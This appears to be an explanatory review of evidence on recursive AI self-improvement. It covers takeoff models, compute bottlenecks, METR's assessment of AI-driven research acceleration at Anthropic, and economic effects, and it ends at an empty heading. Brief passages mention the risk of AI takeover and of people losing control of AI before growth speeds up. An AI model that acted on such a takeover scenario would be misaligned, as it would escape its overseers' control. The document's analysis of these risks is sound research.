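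In the decade before 2023, effective compute for the largest training runs grew by about one tenfold step per year. Higher spending contributed 0.5 of a step, better algorithms 0.4 and cheaper chips 0.1. In Davidson's median case, spending growth falls to 0.3 as budgets and chip supplies reach their limits, while AI doubles the pace of the other two to 0.8 and 0.2, for a total of 1.3 steps per year. Dividing 3.5 steps by 1.3 steps per year gives 2.7 years, which Davidson rounds to three. The full model gives a similar answer, with a median of 2.9 years and an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years, according to *The AI explosion might never happen*, an essay more sceptical about self-improvement.

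Progress in this model accelerates without any sudden jump. Ten years before AI can do every cognitive task, software efficiency takes 2.9 years to double. Two years before, it takes 1.2 years, and one year before, about ten weeks. Davidson also thought that superintelligence would more likely than not follow within another 12 months. The model is therefore good evidence that a quick takeoff does not need a sudden breakthrough. However, it assumes that abilities rise smoothly, so it can't be used as evidence against breakthroughs. It also leaves out the delay between building an AI system and putting it to work, and any need for new data.

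### How strong is the loop today?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* looks for the point at which AI would keep speeding up its own progress even if companies stopped adding people and chips. The paper's name for this is a self-sustaining acceleration. It can begin before AI has taken over all the research. Whether it does depends on three quantities, which the paper multiplies together:

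- how much research effort improves software;
- how much better software improves AI's abilities;
- how much more research gets done when AI's abilities improve.

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1.

The paper sets the first quantity at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It measures abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, and estimates the second quantity at 6.5. The product then exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by about 15%. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

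The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers. Anthropic's engineers have since said in a survey that AI makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. The paper considers even this figure very likely too high, and engineering is only part of research. But the paper expects the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

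The comparison between 9% and 15% depends heavily on how fast software is improving. The paper also lists an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold each year, rather than threefold. With that figure and the paper's other values, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would appear to sustain itself already, based on the survey's 9%. But if the engineers were only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% per point, which is below both thresholds. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying which figures matter than for estimating how close AI is to an explosion.

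The writer and technologist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) uses the same model and calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the threshold is 15%, this implies a gain of only about 1.5% to 3% per point. Naam argues that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He still expects extremely fast progress by the standards of other technologies.

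Writing in September 2026, Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration. In November, the evaluation organisation METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks had about doubled, mostly because of AI. This weakens Naam's point about acceleration but doesn't settle whether the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic was adding chips and researchers at the same time.

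Revenue from AI could also strengthen a feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself. Better AI earns more money, which companies can spend on chips and data to improve AI further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that this wider loop can produce a self-sustaining acceleration even when software alone would not. The acceleration would be slower and more visible from outside than a software-only one, because companies would have to build data centres and find customers.

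### Experiments need chips

AI researchers usually have to test an idea to find out whether it works, and tests take computing power. If the number of chips is fixed, millions of automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to an explosion and states it with a standard formula from economics:

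speed of progress = [½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

*K* is computing power and *L* is intellectual work, and both are 1 today. *ρ* describes how well one can replace the other. If *ρ* is negative and *L* grows without limit while *K* stays at 1, the term with *L* shrinks to zero and the speed of progress approaches an upper limit of 2^(−1/*ρ*).

| *ρ* | Maximum speed of progress, compared with today |
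|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | About 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | About 1,000 times |
| 0 | No limit |

The research group Epoch AI cited an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.4. If AI research worked the same way, it could never exceed about six times its current speed on today's chips, and it would slow down again as ideas became harder to find. Estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum speed between 2 and 100 times today's.

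Forethought doubts that these estimates apply. They come from cases where labour per machine changed by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply intellectual work by thousands or more. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. The median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. AI companies can also run their trials at a smaller scale, or stop them early when they look unpromising, which a washing-machine factory can't do.

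Better software also allows more experiments, since doubling the efficiency of algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can object that researchers learn little about large models from small experiments, so only experiments close in size to the biggest training runs matter. Forethought replies that the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips over the preceding decade, so the world could run fewer such experiments, yet software progress did not slow down. This answers the strictest version of the objection well, but companies were also getting many more chips for smaller experiments during that decade, which would not happen in a software explosion.

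Forethought thinks *ρ* most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that a shortage of chips matters little at first and a great deal later. It gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that an explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to.

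A shortage of chips might limit the value of new ideas as well as the testing of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites research which found that algorithms have improved by about 2.5 times per year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Some methods seem to help only when a company trains on more chips. If that is generally true, automated researchers could invent excellent algorithms but have too little computing power to benefit from them. However, researchers may have found methods suited to ever larger computers because companies were buying them. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might look for and find different methods.

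### Training runs take time

A big improvement usually requires one of the largest training runs, which can take three months or more. Ord calls the time needed for one round of the improvement loop the generation time. The usual equations leave it out because they treat improvement as continuous. Ord shows that if every round takes at least some minimum time, growth can be faster than exponential but can't become infinite on any particular date, because only a finite number of rounds fit into the time before it.

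A minimum doubling time might do little to slow the early part of an explosion. In the example with *r* = 2, the doublings last 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 months, so a minimum of one month has no effect until the seventh doubling. With the limit, software takes about 22 months to become a thousand times as efficient, instead of just under 20, and then improves about 4,000-fold each year.

A long generation time doesn't limit how much better each new model is. If research speeds up and training still takes three months, more improvements accumulate between models. Ord warns that such large steps would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by models of intermediate ability. A training bottleneck could thus make progress slower overall but more abrupt for anyone who sees only the finished models.

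Companies may be able to avoid some of the delay. Eth and Davidson note that more efficient algorithms shorten the training needed to reach a given level of ability, and Chan and colleagues add that developers can keep improving an existing model after its main training. It is unclear how far either method could go. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements soon. For instance, an AI system can rewrite the programs around its model in seconds, but this would bring only limited gains without a better model.

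Ord therefore thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. Growth then speeds up as AI shortens the generation time, settles into a much faster exponential once that time can't fall any further, and levels off as AI approaches some limit. Measurements taken during the process would not show how far it will go, since a loop that is accelerating now may weaken later. The danger also doesn't depend on reaching an extreme. If AI only made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, there would still be a decade's worth of progress every year.

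### Ideas run out and some work stays human

A single value of *r* hides the differences between kinds of software improvement. Some kinds soon reach a limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, using the chip more fully can at most double the program's speed. Improving one part of a system can also leave another part as the bottleneck. Suppose training consists of two processes that each take half of the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, training would be only twice as efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts growth spurts for this reason, with fast progress wherever AI can easily check its own results, until the parts it can't improve limit overall progress.

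Research that AI can't do would also limit the speed of progress. If people had to keep doing a tenth of the work at their present speed, progress could be at most ten times as fast as it is now, however quickly AI did the rest. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which such tasks do not prevent an explosion if AI takes them over fast enough, but there is little evidence about which tasks will take longest to automate.

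In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) thinks that AI research still has plenty of easy improvements left. He sees mathematics as a preview of what AI will do in AI research. In 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. It is especially good at connecting ideas from different fields and trying possibilities without giving up, and Patel thinks AI research rewards these strengths. One AI researcher told him that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years earlier.

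AI has been better at proving theorems than at asking deep new questions or founding new branches of mathematics. Patel argues that this weakness would matter less in AI research, where companies care mainly about whether a method works and where recent progress has needed little new theory. His argument makes a large burst of improvement more believable. It is less informative about what happens after AI has found the connections that people missed, when a high *r* would matter most.

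### Does progress outside code need deployment?

AI might become far better than people at AI research and still be mediocre at running a company or planning a war. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that getting good at most things takes practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. An AI system that improved itself in a sealed data centre would become excellent at passing tests but might learn little about the world the tests were supposed to represent.

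Code is unusual because the text on the internet is the work itself. For most other jobs, the text describes the work or gives advice about it. Reed compares training on such text to teaching a chess program with commentary and no games. Learning more from each example would not help if the right examples do not exist. Simulation would not help either, because its designers would already have to know how customers, voters or enemies will react. Even in programming, tests can mislead. On one well-known benchmark, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

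If Reed is right, superintelligence in most fields can come only after companies have deployed AI widely and collected data from its use. That would make takeoff slower and much more visible. It would also mean that governments should worry less about what AI companies do with their models internally.

Reed credits Patel with an earlier version of this view, but by November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030 and possibly within a year. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says a company can measure general progress without leaving the data centre. It can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. Methods that pass such tests tend to be useful elsewhere. For example, researchers invented the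 transformer for translation, but it is also good at producing images.

Reed and Patel both accept that better data explains much of AI's past progress, but they draw opposite conclusions. Reed concludes that companies have not learned to do more with less data. Patel paid for a study of public training data from 2019 to 2026, which found that data had contributed more than network design. But most of the gains from data came from better filtering and AI-generated text, and AI researchers can do that work without knowing much about any other field. Automated researchers could presumably do it too.

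Patel's tests are good measures of how well a model learns, and success on them would make it more plausible that AI could learn a new job quickly. It would not show that AI could do the job before seeing any of it. The mathematical results don't show this either, because a computer can check a proof but not a business plan. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore considers a narrow acceleration, in software, mathematics and other work with easily verified results, more likely in the near term than a broad one. Progress in messier fields would remain slow.

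A narrow acceleration could still be dangerous. AI can practise breaking into computers inside a data centre, because an attack on a test network either works or fails. The leading companies can also learn from some of what their combined hundreds of millions of users do, so a model that began improving rapidly in private would already have benefited from years of public use. Reed's argument is strongest against the early stories in which a system that has never been deployed masters the world in a week.

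It is a weaker reason to ignore what happens inside the companies, which hold much of the evidence that could settle the dispute, including data on how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI labour. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures, partly because nobody can estimate *r* properly without them.

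## How fast are AI capabilities improving, and is AI the cause?

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small team from METR, given access to some of Anthropic's internal evidence, studied how fast the company's models were improving and how much of the improvement came from AI. The team concluded that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled since October 2025 and that AI was probably the main reason. The estimated speedup depends on how one measures ability, and the conclusion about AI's role depends heavily on evidence that Anthropic did not allow METR to publish.

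### One scale for many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. As models improve, they go from failing almost all of the tasks to solving almost all of them, so a single benchmark can track progress for only a few years. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, using a statistical method similar to the one examiners use to compare students who took different exams. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the actual scores.

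Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a similar index of mathematics questions:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

*θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* describes how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. If *a* is 0.1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, one 10 points better succeeds 73% of the time, and one 40 points better succeeds 98% of the time. Another 10 points of ability would add only one percentage point. It is therefore hard to tell which models are better from a benchmark they have nearly mastered.

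On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI reported in a September 2026 data insight that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In October, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 166, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in November. The previous record was 169, so the gain equals about four months of progress at 14 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call that score higher than the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 a week later.

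Differences of two or three points mean little. Epoch AI first gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164, and later raised both. An overall score also hides uneven abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that GPT-6 Astra initially scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

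A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to those models. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's public models.

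The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR compared AECI's rise since October 2025 with its rise between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that adds other developers' models | 1.4 times |
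| METR's overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, so it made nearly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. But the 95% interval understates the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed gives the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

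Test results show which tasks are harder but do not fully determine how much harder. A model that moves from one difficult task to a harder one has improved a lot if the gap between them is large, but only modestly if it is small. Recent models work at the difficult end of the scale, so the assumed size of these gaps directly affects how fast they seem to have improved.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR considered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also warned that Anthropic may have been improving unusually slowly before October 2025, which would make even an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration.

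Not everyone on the METR team agreed that the pace had doubled, but the estimates all suggest that it increased, and the judgement of people who saw the private data deserves some weight. The public evidence alone supports the claim that progress accelerated more strongly than it supports any particular estimate of how much.

### How much of it comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, a company that now progresses at twice its old pace would progress at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR had no decisive evidence for the figure. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

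METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part at the end of 2025, and one staff member said hiring was probably the biggest. According to Brinsa, another said that programming a single idea could once take up to two days, so researchers skipped some experiments, but that with AI's help they now test far more ideas.

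So far, AI mostly helps people work faster. METR found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers reported early signs of this. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is especially hard to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

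Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers go faster. METR could reveal that a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but not what the redacted text said. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and improving capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

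METR disclosed two possible sources of bias. It could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions, and one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period of contact. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

### What Anthropic had told the public

Three months earlier, Anthropic had said in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR read, was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

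METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied progress 1.97 times as fast as before. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

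The small gap between 1.97 and "not yet 2" matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a factor of two. As Cotra (2026) describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the condition is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought Anthropic had already met the condition. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

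### Did reasoning models arrive late at Anthropic?

AI progress had already sped up once before coding agents were good enough to have caused it. In 2024 developers began to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of ability and tested how well each predicted later results. On three of the four measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

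The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that METR may have found the same effect at a different company. The 2024 acceleration appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, whose improvement sped up in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. So each company seems to have accelerated once, and the industry's best score has not accelerated twice. If large-scale reasoning training explains OpenAI's change, it might explain Anthropic's too.

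This explanation would also help account for METR's figure of 1.4, since adding companies that had already sped up raises the earlier pace. It is consistent with METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. Progress has stayed fast since then. METR thinks AI now sustains it, but a better training method could also keep the pace high for years, as it seems to have done at OpenAI.

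Other developers' results should help settle this. If help from AI is the main cause, companies with equally good coding agents should speed up a second time. The November scores of about 174 for both Anthropic and OpenAI are a first hint of that, but two models are too few to establish a new trend.

### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling productivity

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra calculates this in three steps, starting with effective compute, which grows through larger training runs and better software. AI speeds up only the software part. If each part used to contribute half of the growth, software's contribution has to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5, to double the total while the other half stays the same. If software used to contribute two-thirds, its contribution has to grow to 2.5 times its old level. Cotra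 uses a factor of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

The second step concerns experiments, which need chips that AI does not supply. Cotra assumes that chips and labour matter equally:

speed of software progress = √(*K* × *L*)

*K* is computing power for experiments and *L* is research labour. With *K* fixed, doubling the speed of software progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. If labour replaces computing power less easily, more labour is needed. With a *ρ* of −0.4, the value that fits American manufacturing, tripling the speed would take about 22 times as much labour.

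Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Hiring used to make up for this, but staff numbers still grow at roughly the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to sustain the new pace of progress. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now multiplies research labour by about ten. This is equivalent to each researcher working ten times as fast, which is more useful than having ten times as many staff because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate.

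In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees gave a similar figure, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, since staff voted with emoji and probably did not think about their answers for long. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and crude answer options, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks exactly what question another of these surveys posed and how long people spent on it.

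Records of how much code staff produce avoid that problem but raise others. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Every model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. AI-written code may well be longer than necessary.

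None of these figures is reliable enough to confirm Cotra's estimate of ten. But a tenfold increase in labour is compatible with a twofold increase in progress, so a company could report enormous productivity gains while its models improved only slightly faster.

### Choosing which experiments to run

If chips limit research, an AI system can help most by getting more out of each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill, which researchers call taste, on eight new research tasks, such as selecting training data, adapting a model after its main training and protecting a model against hostile prompts. In each attempt, an AI model or a human expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran every experiment. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and at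 least two attempted each task.

*TasteVal* defines taste by how efficiently someone uses computing power. A researcher with twice the taste of an expert reaches the expert's score in half the time on the same machines. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task, and the best model's efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the best model nine months earlier would have been about 0.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt.

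The result weakens the view that AI will write code while people keep making the important decisions. It also affects the argument about chips, because an AI system that needs half as many experiments in effect doubles the computing power available for them. However, every task in *TasteVal* came with a problem to solve and a way to score the answer. It therefore does not test the ability to decide which problems deserve months of work, which is much of a senior researcher's taste.

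### Has progress been smooth?

The Epoch index has risen fairly steadily, apart from the jump and faster trend that came with reasoning models. Since October 2025 the dispute has been about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that, based on public models alone, progress might have jumped once with Mythos and then continued at the old rate. The scores of later internal models rule out that explanation. They raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9 times.

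A jump could still explain part of the increase. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well. METR's line rises by about 29 points a year, which implies an old rate of about 15 points a year before October 2025. 1.63 times the old rate is about 24 points a year, so a five-point jump would bring the first year's total to 29. The two accounts would differ by about five points in the second year's gain, but there is no second year of data yet.

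Individual abilities can improve more abruptly than the average. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in turning software flaws into working attacks. Its practical advantage in finding flaws was less clear.

Seven months of progress is far too little to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, which requires a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. But that standard suits technologies that improve slowly. A warship seven months ahead of trend would not have been surprising, whereas seven months of AI progress can separate a model that usually fails at a task from one that usually succeeds. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs. Defenders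 could therefore have very little warning of a dangerous ability even if every capability stayed close to its trend.

### A faster pace, an explosion or better test scores?

These measurements leave at least three possibilities open. Progress may have settled at a faster pace, it may be at the start of an explosion in capabilities, or it may have sped up mainly on the kinds of tasks found in benchmarks.

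The third possibility is the easiest to find evidence for. Three of Epoch AI's four measures showed the earlier acceleration, and all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train on the result. The fourth did not. It was based on WeirdML, a machine learning benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused on training for these conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed an acceleration.

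METR's figures have the same limit, since AECI consists of well-specified tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real office tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its index. Models could still be improving quickly at such work while remaining below that standard. AI research also contains many well-specified tasks, so an acceleration limited to those tasks could still speed up AI development.

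More time is needed to tell whether progress is steady or starting to explode. Suppose AECI is now rising by 29 points a year. Over the next six months, it would gain 14.5 points at a steady pace and about 17 if the pace were doubling every year. That difference is no larger than the correction Epoch AI made to its score for GPT-6 Astra. After a full year, the gap would be about 13 points, which would be much easier to detect.

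The tests may be less useful by then. METR notes that models have nearly mastered many of the benchmarks behind AECI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure in public models too. Internal records, such as how much computing power a company needs to reach a given level of performance, could reveal an explosion sooner, but these are the figures Anthropic was least willing to publish.

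## Are economic effects arriving before very powerful AI?

Christiano expects a gradual takeoff in which AI transforms the economy before anyone can build a system powerful enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky thinks growth could stay near its usual rate right up to that point. As of late 2026, AI has changed how programmers work and brought AI companies enormous new revenue, but it has not visibly raised world economic growth.

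### World growth is still about 3%

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that world output grew by 3.4% in 2025 (Xinhua, *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct*, 2026). The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) projected growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.2% in 2027. In July, the IMF cut its 2026 forecast to 3.0% (Quartz, 2026). These rates are far below the growth of about 19% a year needed for output to double in four years.

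War in the Middle East explains much of the expected slowdown. Without the war, the IMF would have forecast 3.4% growth for 2026, the same as its estimate for 2025, so the war does not seem to be masking an AI boom.

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) describes AI as a source of demand that is lifting the economies of countries in the technology supply chain. Making chips and building data centres adds to output even if the chips are never put to useful work. This boost is therefore mostly an effect of investing in AI, whereas the large effects Christiano predicted come from using it.

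The gradual view could still be right despite low growth today, because the four-year doubling could lie ahead. But low growth makes a gradual takeoff hard to reconcile with very early superintelligence. For output to double between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028, it would have to grow by 37% in both 2027 and 2028. Anyone who expects AI to double the economy in a single year before 2029 is therefore almost committed to a sudden takeoff by Christiano's definition. Low growth is also not evidence of safety if, as Kokotajlo argues, people could lose control of AI before growth speeds up.

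### More code than finished software

Programmers adopted AI early, so its effects should be easiest to find in their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a target of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged into the codebase. The company did not limit developers' spending on AI tools.

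| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

Output per developer rose 2.09-fold, but AI may not have caused all of the increase. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, using colleagues whose AI use had not changed as a comparison group to account for other changes that month. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Two other methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think these two methods underestimate a gain that grows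 as developers use AI more.

The company was an unusually favourable place for AI, so the gain elsewhere is probably smaller. Even there, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022 but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This difference matters for the wider economy because banks, hospitals and governments depend heavily on old software. The extra output was also expensive, with spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rising from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

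More code does not necessarily mean more useful software. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

A simple calculation shows how the first two figures could be consistent. Suppose coding is 36% of the work behind a release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and the other 64% takes as long as before. A release then takes 0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8, or about 77%, of the original time, so the same people can produce 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time at all, they could produce only 56% more. Coding's real share may differ, but the calculation shows why better coding agents alone might add little to output until AI also takes over testing, planning and dealing with customers.

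### Fewer openings for young workers

Effects on jobs are smaller and harder to attribute to AI. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. In October, the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount.

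One would expect this pattern if firms used AI to do some junior work and kept their existing staff. But firms also tend to stop hiring before they lay anyone off in an ordinary slowdown. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. AI may well have made it harder to start a career in some occupations, but the studies do not show a change as large as a gradual takeoff would eventually bring.

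### Revenue slowed while measured progress doubled

Of the economic measures, AI companies' revenue has moved most. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing. It grew by about 144% from the first quarter to the second and by about 47% from the second to the third. Those rates imply increases of about $6.8 billion and $5.4 billion, so growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms.

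Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion a quarter is less than 0.1% of world output, so it could keep multiplying for some time without visibly changing world growth. If it kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would rise almost fivefold each year. In Christiano's simple model, which adds AI output to human output, AI output growing that fast would produce a sudden takeoff. The first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI produced about three-eighths as much as people, after AI had raised total output by less than 40% over the previous four years. However, revenue is only a rough guide to AI output, and no company is likely to sustain that growth rate for long.

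Patel (2026), in the November interview *Paul Christiano*, asked why revenue growth is slowing if METR is right that AI progress has doubled. The slowdown evidently does not reassure Christiano, who gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and put the risk of an AI takeover in that time closer to 10% than to 1%.

Several things could explain the puzzle. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, while customers often need help with work that is hard to specify. Competition may push prices down, so that use grows faster than revenue. Anthropic may also have been short of computing power, since it blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. If chips are the main limit, revenue growth should speed up again as new data centres open, but extra chips will not help much if the models are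 less useful than their test scores suggest.

### The case for slow adoption

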